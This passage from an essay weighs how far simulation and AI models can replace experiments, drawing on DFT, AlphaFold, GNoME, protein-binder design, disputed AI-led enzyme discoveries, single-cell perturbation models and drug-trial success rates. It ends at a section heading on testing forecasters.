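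Manufacturers of composite airframes also still rely heavily on physical tests, according to Herman and Doeland's *Reliability of Composite Analysis*. In June 2026 a DLR board member told reporters that certification by analysis might speed up new technology, but Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026) still described it as a "long-pursued idea". Regulatory caution accounts for part of the delay. The technical case was also incomplete, since researchers in Japan still planned to check calculations of an aircraft's basic stability against flight-test data, according to JAXA's *Research and Development on Aircraft Certification DX(Flyability)* (2025).

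### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States stopped full testing of its nuclear weapons before it had a simulation to replace the tests. It carried out the last of its 1,054 nuclear tests on 23 September 1992. Congress then imposed a moratorium, which later presidents extended, and in the mid-1990s the government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain confidence in the weapons without full tests.

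The weapons laboratories take apart a sample of warheads each year to look for ageing and defects. They also run experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, and use supercomputers to calculate how any change they find would affect a weapon. The directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories then report on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether an explosive test is necessary. The commander of US Strategic Command makes a separate assessment, and the results go to the president.

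This system depends heavily on the old tests. Scientists check their programs against records of past explosions, and the laboratories keep refurbished weapons close to designs that the government tested before 1992. Even for the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, officials have said that the nuclear components will draw on designs already in service or previously tested. Simulations therefore extract more from old tests, as the data-processing inequality allows, but they could not have replaced the whole testing programme.

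People argued before the moratorium about whether this would be enough. A 1987 report from Livermore found that about a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed explosive tests after deployment to resolve problems. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, replied in a review for Congress that most of the problems came from designs that had entered the stockpile without adequate testing. He argued that thoroughly tested designs could do without further explosive tests. Both sides assumed that a new design without test data would be risky.

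A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2012 that the country could maintain its weapons without explosive tests if it kept funding the programme. In November 2025, after President Donald Trump had called for new testing, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. These judgements come from people with access to the classified evidence, but outsiders cannot check them against results, as they can with weather forecasts. The country has carried out no explosive tests since 1992 that could confirm the assessments, and none of its earlier tests used parts as old as some in today's stockpile. The case is good evidence that governments will accept simulation in place of tests, but weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy.

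### Density functional theory

Materials scientists have many tests to compare their calculations with. The Schrödinger equation governs the materials they study, but the amount of numbers needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory (DFT) is the approximation that made calculations on real materials practical.

In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of a material's electrons, in their lowest-energy state, is enough in principle to determine its energy. The density is one number for each point in space. On a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points it takes a million numbers, whether the material has 10 electrons or 1,000. A year later Kohn and Lu Sham turned this into a practical method. They replaced the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not repel one another but have the same density, and wrote the energy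 as

E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + H[n] + E_xc[n]

Here n is the density, T is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons, V is their attraction to the atomic nuclei, and H is the ordinary electrical repulsion of the electron cloud. The last term, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything the other three leave out. It is usually a small part of the total, but nobody knows a practical exact formula for it.

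The simplest substitute is the local density approximation (LDA), which treats each point in the material as if it belonged to a uniform gas of electrons with the density found at that point. David Ceperley and Berni Alder calculated the energy of such a gas in 1980, using a quantum simulation that takes much more computation than the LDA. The data behind an approximation can therefore come from a more exact calculation on an easier problem instead of from a laboratory.

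The cost of an ordinary DFT calculation grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, N³. A more accurate method called GW, which accounts better for how electrons respond to one another, typically grows as N⁴. Suppose a computer needs one minute for a DFT calculation on 100 electrons and one hour for GW:

| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.1 years |
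| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 11,400 years |

For some materials, there are versions of density functional theory (DFT) whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. But a speck of metal large enough to contain a realistic crack has billions of atoms, so metallurgists can't calculate how long a turbine blade will last this way.

The errors depend on the property, and one of the hardest to calculate is the band gap, the energy an electron needs to move freely through a semiconductor. It determines the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb. The measured gap of silicon is about 1.17 electronvolts at low temperature, and LDA gives roughly half that. For germanium LDA gives no gap, although the real one is about 0.7 electronvolts. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues published results from an improved version of GW. These were far more accurate, but still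 wrong by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

More computing power cannot remove all of the error in band gaps calculated with standard DFT. The theory is built to find the total energy of the lowest state, whereas the band gap depends on how the energy changes when an electron is added or removed. Even with the exact exchange-correlation formula, the energy levels of the theory's imaginary electrons would generally give the wrong gap.

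DFT does much better on the energy released when elements form a compound. In 2015 Scott Kirklin and colleagues compared 1,670 calculated formation energies with measurements and found an average difference of 0.096 electronvolts per atom. Repeated measurements of the same compound differed by an average of 0.082 electronvolts per atom, so part of the apparent error probably came from the experiments. Operators of large DFT databases commonly adjust their results to match known compounds in order to reach this accuracy.

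A calculation with errors of this size can still reduce the number of experiments. If it reliably eliminates 90 out of 100 candidates, chemists have only ten to make, and their measurements will expose the remaining mistakes. The approximations are also improving. In 2025 Microsoft researchers presented Skala, a neural network that computes the exchange-correlation energy. They trained it on a large set of computationally intensive, nearly exact calculations, and it came within about 1 kilocalorie per mole of the reference values for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. This supports the idea that researchers can calibrate calculations against other calculations instead of experiments, though so far the evidence is strongest for small molecules.

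### Superconductors predicted before anyone made them

The best case for calculation in materials science is a family of hydrogen-rich superconductors, which carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. In conventional superconductors, atomic vibrations bind electrons into pairs, and physicists have had a detailed theory of this since about 1960. The physicist Neil Ashcroft argued in 1968 that metallic hydrogen should have a very high critical temperature because its light atoms vibrate fast, and in 2004 he extended the idea to hydrogen-rich compounds.

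To predict one, researchers have a search program propose many arrangements of the atoms and use DFT to find the one that is most stable at a given pressure. They then calculate how its atoms vibrate and how strongly the vibrations affect the electrons. The theory still needs one number for the repulsion between paired electrons, and they normally take it from experience with other superconductors, trying values from 0.10 to 0.13. That choice produces most of the spread in these predictions:

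| Compound | Predicted critical temperature | Measured critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| CaH₆ | 220–235 K at 150 GPa (2012) | 215 K at 172 GPa (2022) |
| H₃S | 191–204 K at 200 GPa (2014) | 203 K at 155 GPa (2015) |
| LaH₁₀ | 274–286 K at 210 GPa (2017) | 250 K at 170 GPa (2019) |

(K stands for kelvins above absolute zero, so 250 K is −23 °C. A pressure of 150 gigapascals, or GPa, is about 1.5 million times that of the atmosphere.)

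These predictions are impressive because the compounds do not exist under ordinary conditions, and each experiment requires squeezing a microscopic sample between two diamonds, which would have made trial and error impractically slow. The expectation about past data holds only loosely here. Nobody had measurements of these crystals to calibrate on, but the approximations had worked for other conventional superconductors and carried over because the mechanism was the same.

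The experiments did more than confirm the calculations, though. Mikhail Eremets's group at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry found the superconductivity of H₃S while squeezing a different compound, H₂S, which Yinwei Li and colleagues had predicted would superconduct at about 80 K. The H₂S broke down under pressure, and the much higher critical temperature came from the H₃S that formed. Defang Duan and colleagues had separately calculated the value for H₃S in the table. Theory had identified the right elements and, in Duan's case, the right crystal, but the experimenters made that crystal by a route they had not planned.

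Some predictions have failed. Theorists expected the yttrium compound YH₁₀ to superconduct above 300 K, but Eremets's group failed to make it at pressures up to 410 GPa, in work published in 2021. The table lists compounds that worked, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. A larger test came in October 2025, when a Chinese team reported superconductivity at up to 298 K in LaSc₂H₂₄, a compound that theorists had predicted the year before. If other laboratories confirm the result, a theoretical prediction will have led to a superconductor that works at room temperature, though only under enormous pressure.

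Simulation has been less successful with copper-based superconductors, which Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered by experiment in 1986 and physicists have studied intensively ever since. They obey the same Schrödinger equation as the hydrides, but their electrons affect one another so strongly that the usual approximations break down. For example, LDA predicts that one parent compound, La₂CuO₄, is a metal, when it is an insulator. No accepted theory yet lets physicists calculate the critical temperature of a new copper compound as confidently as they can for a hydride. Knowing the equation and having forty years of data are not enough without an approximation that holds for the material.

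### GNoME's crystals

In November 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a much broader search. Their system, GNoME, proposed new crystals, estimated their energies with a neural network, and checked the promising ones with DFT. The results became training data for the next round. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to previously known materials. About 381,000 new crystals remained stable when these were also compared with one another. Some 48,000 stable crystals had been known before.

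Merchant and colleagues reported that other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures. This is good evidence that the method can find real crystals, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. It also doesn't show how many materials chemists found because of GNoME.

The neural network's energies differed from DFT's by an average of 0.011 electronvolts per atom, far less than the 0.096 that Kirklin and colleagues found between DFT and experiment. The comparison is rough, because part of the 0.096 comes from experimental error and some errors cancel when the stabilities of similar compounds are compared. But a network trained to reproduce DFT will also reproduce DFT's errors, and a larger network would not correct them.

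In 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the published structures and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the structures contained scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium, which hardly anyone could use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling a predicted compound a material before anyone had shown that it had a function. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and replied that GNoME had supplied far more candidates than scientists had before, and that researchers had already made hundreds of them.

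I think both sides are right about different things. GNoME is a large advance in predicting the results of DFT calculations with little computation, and a list of candidates can save work even if most of them are useless. But the number of experiments the list will save depends on how often chemists succeed in making the compounds they choose from it, compared with the ones they would have chosen anyway. The count of 381,000 stable crystals is weak evidence about that.

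### What the A-Lab made

A companion paper seemed to provide such a test. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues had built the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software chose recipes using the scientific literature and the results of earlier attempts. The targets were compounds that should be stable or nearly so, according to calculations by Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days.

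Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reviewed all the claimed successes and concluded, in a paper published in March 2024, that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and about two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds in which the atoms were disordered.

Disorder is a basic problem for these predictions. Suppose a compound contains two metals whose atoms are about the same size. A standard calculation assigns each metal its own positions in the crystal, because it needs a pattern that repeats, and compares energies at absolute zero. In a furnace the metals may share the same positions at random. For an equal mixture, the randomness lowers the free energy, which decides what is stable at a given temperature, by kT ln 2 for each shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the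 temperature. At 1,000 °C that comes to

8.62 × 10⁻⁵ × 1,273 × 0.693 ≈ 0.076 electronvolts

If the ordered arrangement is favoured by less than this, disorder is likely to win. The calculation can then be right about the ordered crystal and still predict the wrong product. In 2025 Konstantin Jakob and colleagues trained a model on known crystals to recognise compounds prone to disorder, and estimated that disorder would affect most of GNoME's predictions.

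Ceder defended the A-Lab's results. He accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did carry out the syntheses with little human help, which is useful whether or not the products were new. But the original figure of 41 in 58 is not reliable evidence for prediction, because critics dispute whether the products were the predicted compounds.

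The same problem came up again in 2025. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures with requested properties, and its developers asked for one with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 GPa. Their collaborators made the proposed compound, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 GPa, which was reasonably close for a computer-generated design. But the sample was disordered, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that it was a compound known since 1972 that had also been in MatterGen's training data, which made the claim to have found a new material doubtful.

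These systems had a well-understood equation and plenty of past data. Their difficulties came mostly from the difference between the perfect crystals they calculated at absolute zero and the materials that come out of a furnace. The hydride searches also simplified, but they dealt with a small set of light, simple compounds at high pressure, which left fewer possibilities for the calculation to miss. Boeing's wings have a similar advantage, since the factory builds nearly the shape that the engineers simulated, and the air at cruising speed behaves much as it did around the previous wing. When the real object or conditions differ from those in the calculation, somebody has to measure the difference. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead the GNoME project, co-founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with $300 million in initial funding, much of it for automated laboratories that will run physical experiments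 and train AI models on the results.

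## Proteins, cells and medicines

Biologists face a version of the crystal problem with proteins. A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid, and most proteins work only after the chain has folded into a particular shape. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen and colleagues unfolded an enzyme in a test tube and found that it could refold into its working shape by itself. For proteins like this one, the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. Reading a sequence is easy, but measuring a shape can take a laboratory months or years, so a way to calculate the shape from the sequence would be very valuable.

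### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. In a common version of the argument, each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, which gives the chain 3^100 ≈ 5 × 10^47 shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take about 10^27 years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Levinthal concluded that contacts between neighbouring amino acids form quickly and guide the rest of the chain. A protein is therefore like the lock whose switches click when they are in the right position, because partly correct folding helps it reach its final shape. The number of possible shapes is thus a poor measure of how hard the problem is.

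One way to predict the shape is to simulate the forces on every atom. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen, David Shaw and colleagues did this for 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, using a supercomputer built for the purpose. Most of the simulated proteins folded into nearly the shape measured by experiment. Typical proteins are several times longer and fold more slowly, so simulating them takes far too much computing for routine use.

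AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, uses records instead. It first collects related sequences from other organisms and aligns them. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 85 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes one larger may spoil the fit unless another mutation makes its partner smaller, so the two positions tend to change together across species. A neural network turns such correlations into a table with an entry for every pair of positions. It updates the table many times and learns to keep the entries consistent, since two positions that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. A final stage places each amino acid in space, and the program feeds the result back through the network several times.

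The organisers of CASP, a contest held every two years, test such programs on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

The network learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. DeepMind said in 2020 that the training set contained about 170,000 structures. The version that John Jumper and colleagues described in 2021 used structures released up to April 2018, when the archive held about 140,000. John Kendrew's group had published the first protein structure, of myoglobin, in 1958, so the collection took sixty years of work. The archive's American operators use a rough figure of $100,000 per structure, which would put the cost of measuring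 140,000 structures at $14 billion.

Much of AlphaFold's success therefore depends on experiments that other people had already done. Its other source of data, databases of billions of protein sequences, is in effect a record of experiments by natural selection, because organisms whose proteins failed to fold left few descendants. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to align.

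By 2022 DeepMind had published AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about 35% of which counted as highly accurate. That is around 500 good predictions for each structure in the training set, although many of the proteins resemble one another. AlphaFold may not have needed all of that training data. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt it and found that 10,000 protein chains, under a tenth of the data, were enough to reach nearly the same accuracy early in training. A better reasoner in 1990 might have needed far fewer structures than biologists collected, but it would still have needed thousands, along with the protein sequences, most of which nobody had read yet.

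### Designing proteins that bind

Predicting natural proteins could partly depend on recognising their relatives. Design is a harder test because the desired protein doesn't exist yet. The usual task is to make a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. Researchers make the designed proteins in a laboratory and count those that bind detectably to the target as hits.

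BindCraft, published by Martin Pacesa and colleagues in 2025, runs AlphaFold in reverse. It starts with a random sequence and uses AlphaFold to predict how the resulting protein would sit against the target. It then calculates how each amino acid affects the quality of the predicted contact, changes the sequence to improve it, and repeats. Other programs redesign the parts of the protein that do not touch the target and discard candidates that look unlikely to fold.

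Three other projects provide a comparison. In 2022, Longxing Cao and colleagues designed protein binders mostly with older, physics-based software. Their Seattle institute followed in 2023 with RFdiffusion, which uses a neural network to generate protein shapes. In 2025, the company Chai Discovery announced Chai-2, which designs antibodies. These are harder to predict because their binding loops are flexible.

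| Method | Targets | Designs tested per target | Share that were hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2022 | 12 | 15,000–100,000 | usually well under 1% |
| RFdiffusion, 2023 | 5 | 95 | 19% |
| BindCraft, 2025 | 12 | from a handful to about 50 | 46% on average (10–100%) |
| Chai-2, 2025 | 52 | up to 20 | 16% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the targets and the threshold for a hit differ. RFdiffusion's developers, for example, required a signal at least half as strong as that of a known binder, at a fairly high concentration. But the improvement is far too large for such differences to explain. Raising the hit rate from 0.2% to 20% cuts the number of designs a laboratory tests for each success from 500 to five, an acceleration factor of 100.

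The averages also don't show how much success depends on the target. If every Chai-2 design had an independent 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would produce at least one hit for 97% of targets. The company reported hits for only half of them, so the method evidently works well on some targets and hardly at all on others.

A 2026 campaign showed the same pattern. Anthropic gave its Claude models an initial prompt and let them design binders for 15 targets with little further help. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports hit rates above 20% overall, but the rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* gives hit rates of 22.6% for one model and 26.7% for another when they handled all the targets together, and 35.1% when they took one at a time. A typical campaign achieves 10 to 15%. Against a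 protein called RBX1, the best model's hit rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier competition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*.

These are the developer's own figures, although outside companies helped validate the designs. Anthropic chose most of the targets because researchers had studied them extensively. This makes comparison easier, but the models may have had information about proteins that bind to these targets. The test is therefore a fair measure of what a well-informed designer can do, but weaker evidence of how the models would perform on a target nobody has worked on.

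Success is rarer when many molecules have to work together than when two have to bind. This is true even of ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria. Its genome has 5,386 letters, about 850 times fewer than that of the bacterium it infects, and codes for 11 proteins. Some of its genes overlap, so one letter can affect two proteins. *Собрать и объяснить* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that researchers tested nearly 300 variants of the genome proposed by an AI model, and 16 of them, about 5%, were viable.

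A second group measured the effect of every single-letter substitution in the same genome. A laboratory can test all 16,158 of these, but there are about 130 million ways to change two letters, so researchers have to predict the effects of most combinations.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

Designed proteins have a known purpose, but biologists do not know what most natural proteins do, although they have the sequences and often predicted shapes. Public databases may therefore contain discoveries that nobody has had time to look for. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had made such a discovery.

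Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the copies gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One report described viruses in which the enzyme's gene lies next to a long row of repeated DNA. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

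Some of the evidence that the repeats do something came from an experiment published in 2022 by other scientists, who recorded the RNA that one of these viruses produces during an infection but did not study ART. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that Anthropic's team found many small RNA molecules from the repeats in those records, and then produced similar molecules by putting the repeats into *E. coli*. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or what the system is for.

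Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports him saying that the group had shared its research with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, adds that he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA in the same data more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access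 to those conversations.

Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot demonstrate it. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six people who wrote the paper are senior molecular biologists.

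*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, gives some evidence that Claude found the repeats independently. Session records show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, and the researchers traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude therefore probably didn't simply recite a description, but earlier knowledge, whatever its source, could still have influenced where it began searching or which of 3,500 candidates it thought worth reporting.

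The dispute affects any estimate of how much time the AI saved. If Claude started from public data and a short prompt, it did in 21 hours what Anthropic says takes an expert weeks or months. If it had help from four years of research in Copenhagen, the comparison is meaningless. Either way, the pattern was already in public databases, along with a relevant experiment. Like the hot-air balloon, the discovery could have been made earlier, and it shows that biologists have not exhausted the data they already hold. Finding out what ART does will still take experiments.

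In November 2026 Anthropic reported a second project, on vaults, hollow particles that animal cells contain by the thousand. Biologists discovered them in 1986 and still don't know their function. Claude searched 15 billion protein sequences for bacterial and viral relatives of the main vault protein. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Claude helped choose 44 genes, that 15 of them gave a protein the team could purify, and that 7 of those proteins formed particles like vaults. About one in six candidates therefore formed particles, and nobody could have said which ones would without making the proteins.

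Outside biologists gave much of the credit to the laboratory. In Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), Edward Marcotte said the search result was unsurprising because earlier studies had pointed to such proteins, and he considered the experimental confirmation the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, said it was hard to tell how much was due to Claude and how much to the company's money. Mestre has also complained about this project, because he had been using Claude to write software that models the assembly of similar particles. Anthropic denies that his work influenced its analysis.

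### Predicting what a cell will do

A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and many drugs work by changing the activity of one or two of them. A model that could predict how the rest respond would save many experiments. Several groups have tried to build one by training large neural networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models with methods that need almost no computing. They first used data from an experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of changing the other pairs.

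The rival was a formula. If y^A and y^B are the activity levels (as logarithms) after changing gene A or gene B alone, and y^0 is the level in untreated cells, the additive prediction for changing both is

y^A + y^B − y^0

Suppose activating A doubles the output of a third gene and activating B triples it. Adding the logarithms means multiplying the effects, so the formula predicts a sixfold increase. All the neural networks had substantially larger errors than this formula, which used no data on the pairs.

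This result shows that cells have some usable regularities. Measurements on 100 single genes give a decent prediction for all 4,950 possible pairs, because most effects add together. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions, cases where a gene's response to a pair differed clearly from the additive prediction, out of a possible 124,000, or about 4%. In Li, Sudarsanam and Frey's engineering experiments, 11% of two-factor interactions were active, although the two studies used different thresholds.

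The models failed to predict the interactions, which a formula cannot predict either and which a drug developer would most like to know about. None identified them better than a baseline that predicts no change. The models rarely predicted synergistic interactions, and were usually wrong when they did.

A second set of tests covered genes with no perturbations in the training data. The additive formula can't be used for these genes because it needs measurements of each gene perturbed alone. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues instead predicted the same response for every gene, the average across all the other perturbations. No neural network consistently beat that average or a simple linear model, which suggests that the networks had learned little about how genes differ.

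A linear model that had learned about the genes from perturbation experiments in a different line of cells did consistently better than the other approaches. Learning from an atlas of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit. This is the identifiability problem again, since researchers often can't tell from undisturbed cells which gene drives which, however many cells they measure.

Earlier studies had reached more optimistic conclusions partly because they compared the models with weaker methods. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the models in 2023, compared its predictions for unseen single genes with those of an older neural network, a method based on an inferred gene network, and a prediction of no change, but not with the average response. Other groups have since confirmed that simple methods perform well. Wong,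 Hill and Moccia (2025) did so at Pfizer in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, and *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established models across ten datasets.

Developers have responded with new models and new measures. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* includes the linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues as a comparison. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* presents a model that learns from many perturbation experiments at once. It predicts the results of untried combinations of a perturbation and a cell type better than competing models do, provided that its training data include both in other combinations. Some benchmarks score other aspects of the response, and the large networks do better on those. A 2026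 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out". In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported another good result for a simple method. It used four datasets and a somewhat different task, which was to predict how one group of cells responds to a treatment already tested on other groups.

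Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and most of the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Their study is strong evidence against the claims made for those models, but much weaker evidence that better prediction is impossible. The sloppy model of rat cells, for example, predicted one protein's response to a drug from only 14 experiments.

### What happens in patients

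Before a company tests a drug in people, it has usually tested it in cells and animals, and believes that it will work. Clinical trials show how often such beliefs are right. Phase 1 trials look mainly at safety and dose in a small number of people, phase 2 trials are usually the first serious test of whether the drug helps, and phase 3 trials confirm the result in a larger group. The trade association BIO and its partners followed 9,704 development programmes from 2011 to 2020:

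| Step | Share that moved on |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 52.0% |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 28.9% |
| Phase 3 to application | 57.8% |
| Application to approval | 90.6% |
| All four steps | 7.9% |

Andrew Lo and colleagues, who traced individual drugs through a different database, put the overall success rate at 13.8%. The estimate depends on how researchers count missing records and programmes that companies drop for business reasons. In BIO's figures, the success rate is lowest in phase 2, where trials first test whether the drug works.

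Richard Harrison reviewed drugs that failed in phase 2 or 3 between 2013 and 2015. Of the 174 failures with a stated reason, 52% were for lack of efficacy and 24% for safety. Most drugs that fail for lack of efficacy bind to their target, but changing the target usually doesn't help the patient enough. Researchers can't learn this from calculations on the molecule, because it depends on the disease.

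The record of AI-designed drugs fits this explanation. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many drugs from AI-focused companies succeeded in trials completed by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, far above the usual rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 did. If their true chance of success in phase 2 were the usual 28.9%, four or more of ten would still succeed about a third of the time, so this result is no evidence of an improvement. The phase 1 result is more impressive and suggests that AI helps to make molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well. It may also be partly due to young companies' reluctance to abandon their only product.

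Individual trials of drugs developed with AI have had mixed results. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial with 71 patients, the volume of air that patients on the highest dose could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks, while it fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Recursion Pharmaceuticals used AI to analyse images of cells and pick out an existing compound, REC-994, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. The company dropped it in 2025, when longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of a benefit. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 failed in phase 2 in 2023.

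The most advanced success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger designed with heavy use of physics-based simulation. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials. Computation produced a better molecule, but earlier trials in patients had already largely shown that the target works, and in 2022 regulators had approved another psoriasis drug that acts on the same protein. At the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug whose molecule AI had designed.

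### Missing data or missing structure

Predictions are less accurate for cells than for proteins, and less accurate still for patients. This may be because biologists have too few measurements of the right kind to find the regularities that exist, or because there are few regularities and each gene, tissue and disease has to be learned separately.

The data certainly get much scarcer from proteins to cells to patients. AlphaFold had 140,000 structures, each with the positions of thousands of atoms. The test on pairs of genes covered 124 of the roughly 200 million pairs in a human cell, and only in one kind of cell. BIO's decade of trials contains 12,728 decisions about whether a drug moved to the next step, which would fit into 1.6 kilobytes as yes/no answers. Trials record far more than that about each patient, but companies keep much of it private, and most of it concerns drugs that act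 on a few hundred familiar targets.

Better data have also helped before. Ismail Kola and John Landis reported that in 1991 about 40% of failures in clinical development came from the way the body absorbed and processed the drug, and that by 2000 the share was about 10%. In between, companies learned to test for these problems in the laboratory. Human genetics can similarly help predict efficacy. The health of people born with a less active version of a gene suggests what lifelong use of a drug that blocks it would do. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs whose targets were supported by such genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market as drugs without it.

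But proteins also have more regularities to find than gene regulation does. They all obey the same physics at the same small scale, and evolution has reused a limited stock of shapes, somewhere over a thousand. The regulatory connections between genes, however, differ between tissues and depend on a cell's history. In the perturbation tests, the best linear model learned from one cell line and predicted another, and it was more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in both, as one would expect if the regularities exist but hold only in limited contexts.

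An experiment could tell the explanations apart. Researchers would train a model on more and more perturbations, and each time measure its error on genes and cell types that they had kept out entirely. Over a wide range, such errors often follow a curve like

error = a + b × n^(−c)

where n is the number of training experiments and a, b and c are constants. If data are the only thing missing, the floor a should be no higher than the disagreement between two repeats of the same experiment. A higher floor would mean that something else is missing. It could be a variable that nobody recorded, such as the stage of each cell's growth, and measuring more about each cell would then lower the floor. If it didn't, or if the model improved only on genes closely related to ones it had already seen, missing structure would be the better explanation.

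The exponent c matters as much as the floor. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes four times as many experiments if c is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if c is 0.1. In the second case, the regularities are of almost no practical use to anyone with a limited budget.

For cells, the evidence so far suggests that missing data limits predictions more than network size does, since adding data from perturbation experiments improved predictions more consistently than using bigger networks. This evidence is still thin because it comes from a few cell lines and mostly from changes to one gene at a time. Nobody can properly run the same comparison for patients. A laboratory can perturb thousands of genes in a single experiment, but each new clinical data point requires a trial, and a drug takes about ten years to get through all its trials.

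## How well people and AI models predict results before the experiment

A company that starts a phase 2 trial is forecasting that its drug will help patients, although most drugs that reach that stage go no further. Before any experiment, researchers can write down the result they expect and later compare it with the actual one. The comparison directly measures how far reasoning could replace experiments, from completely if the forecasts are always right to not at all if they are no better than guesses.

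### How to test a forecaster

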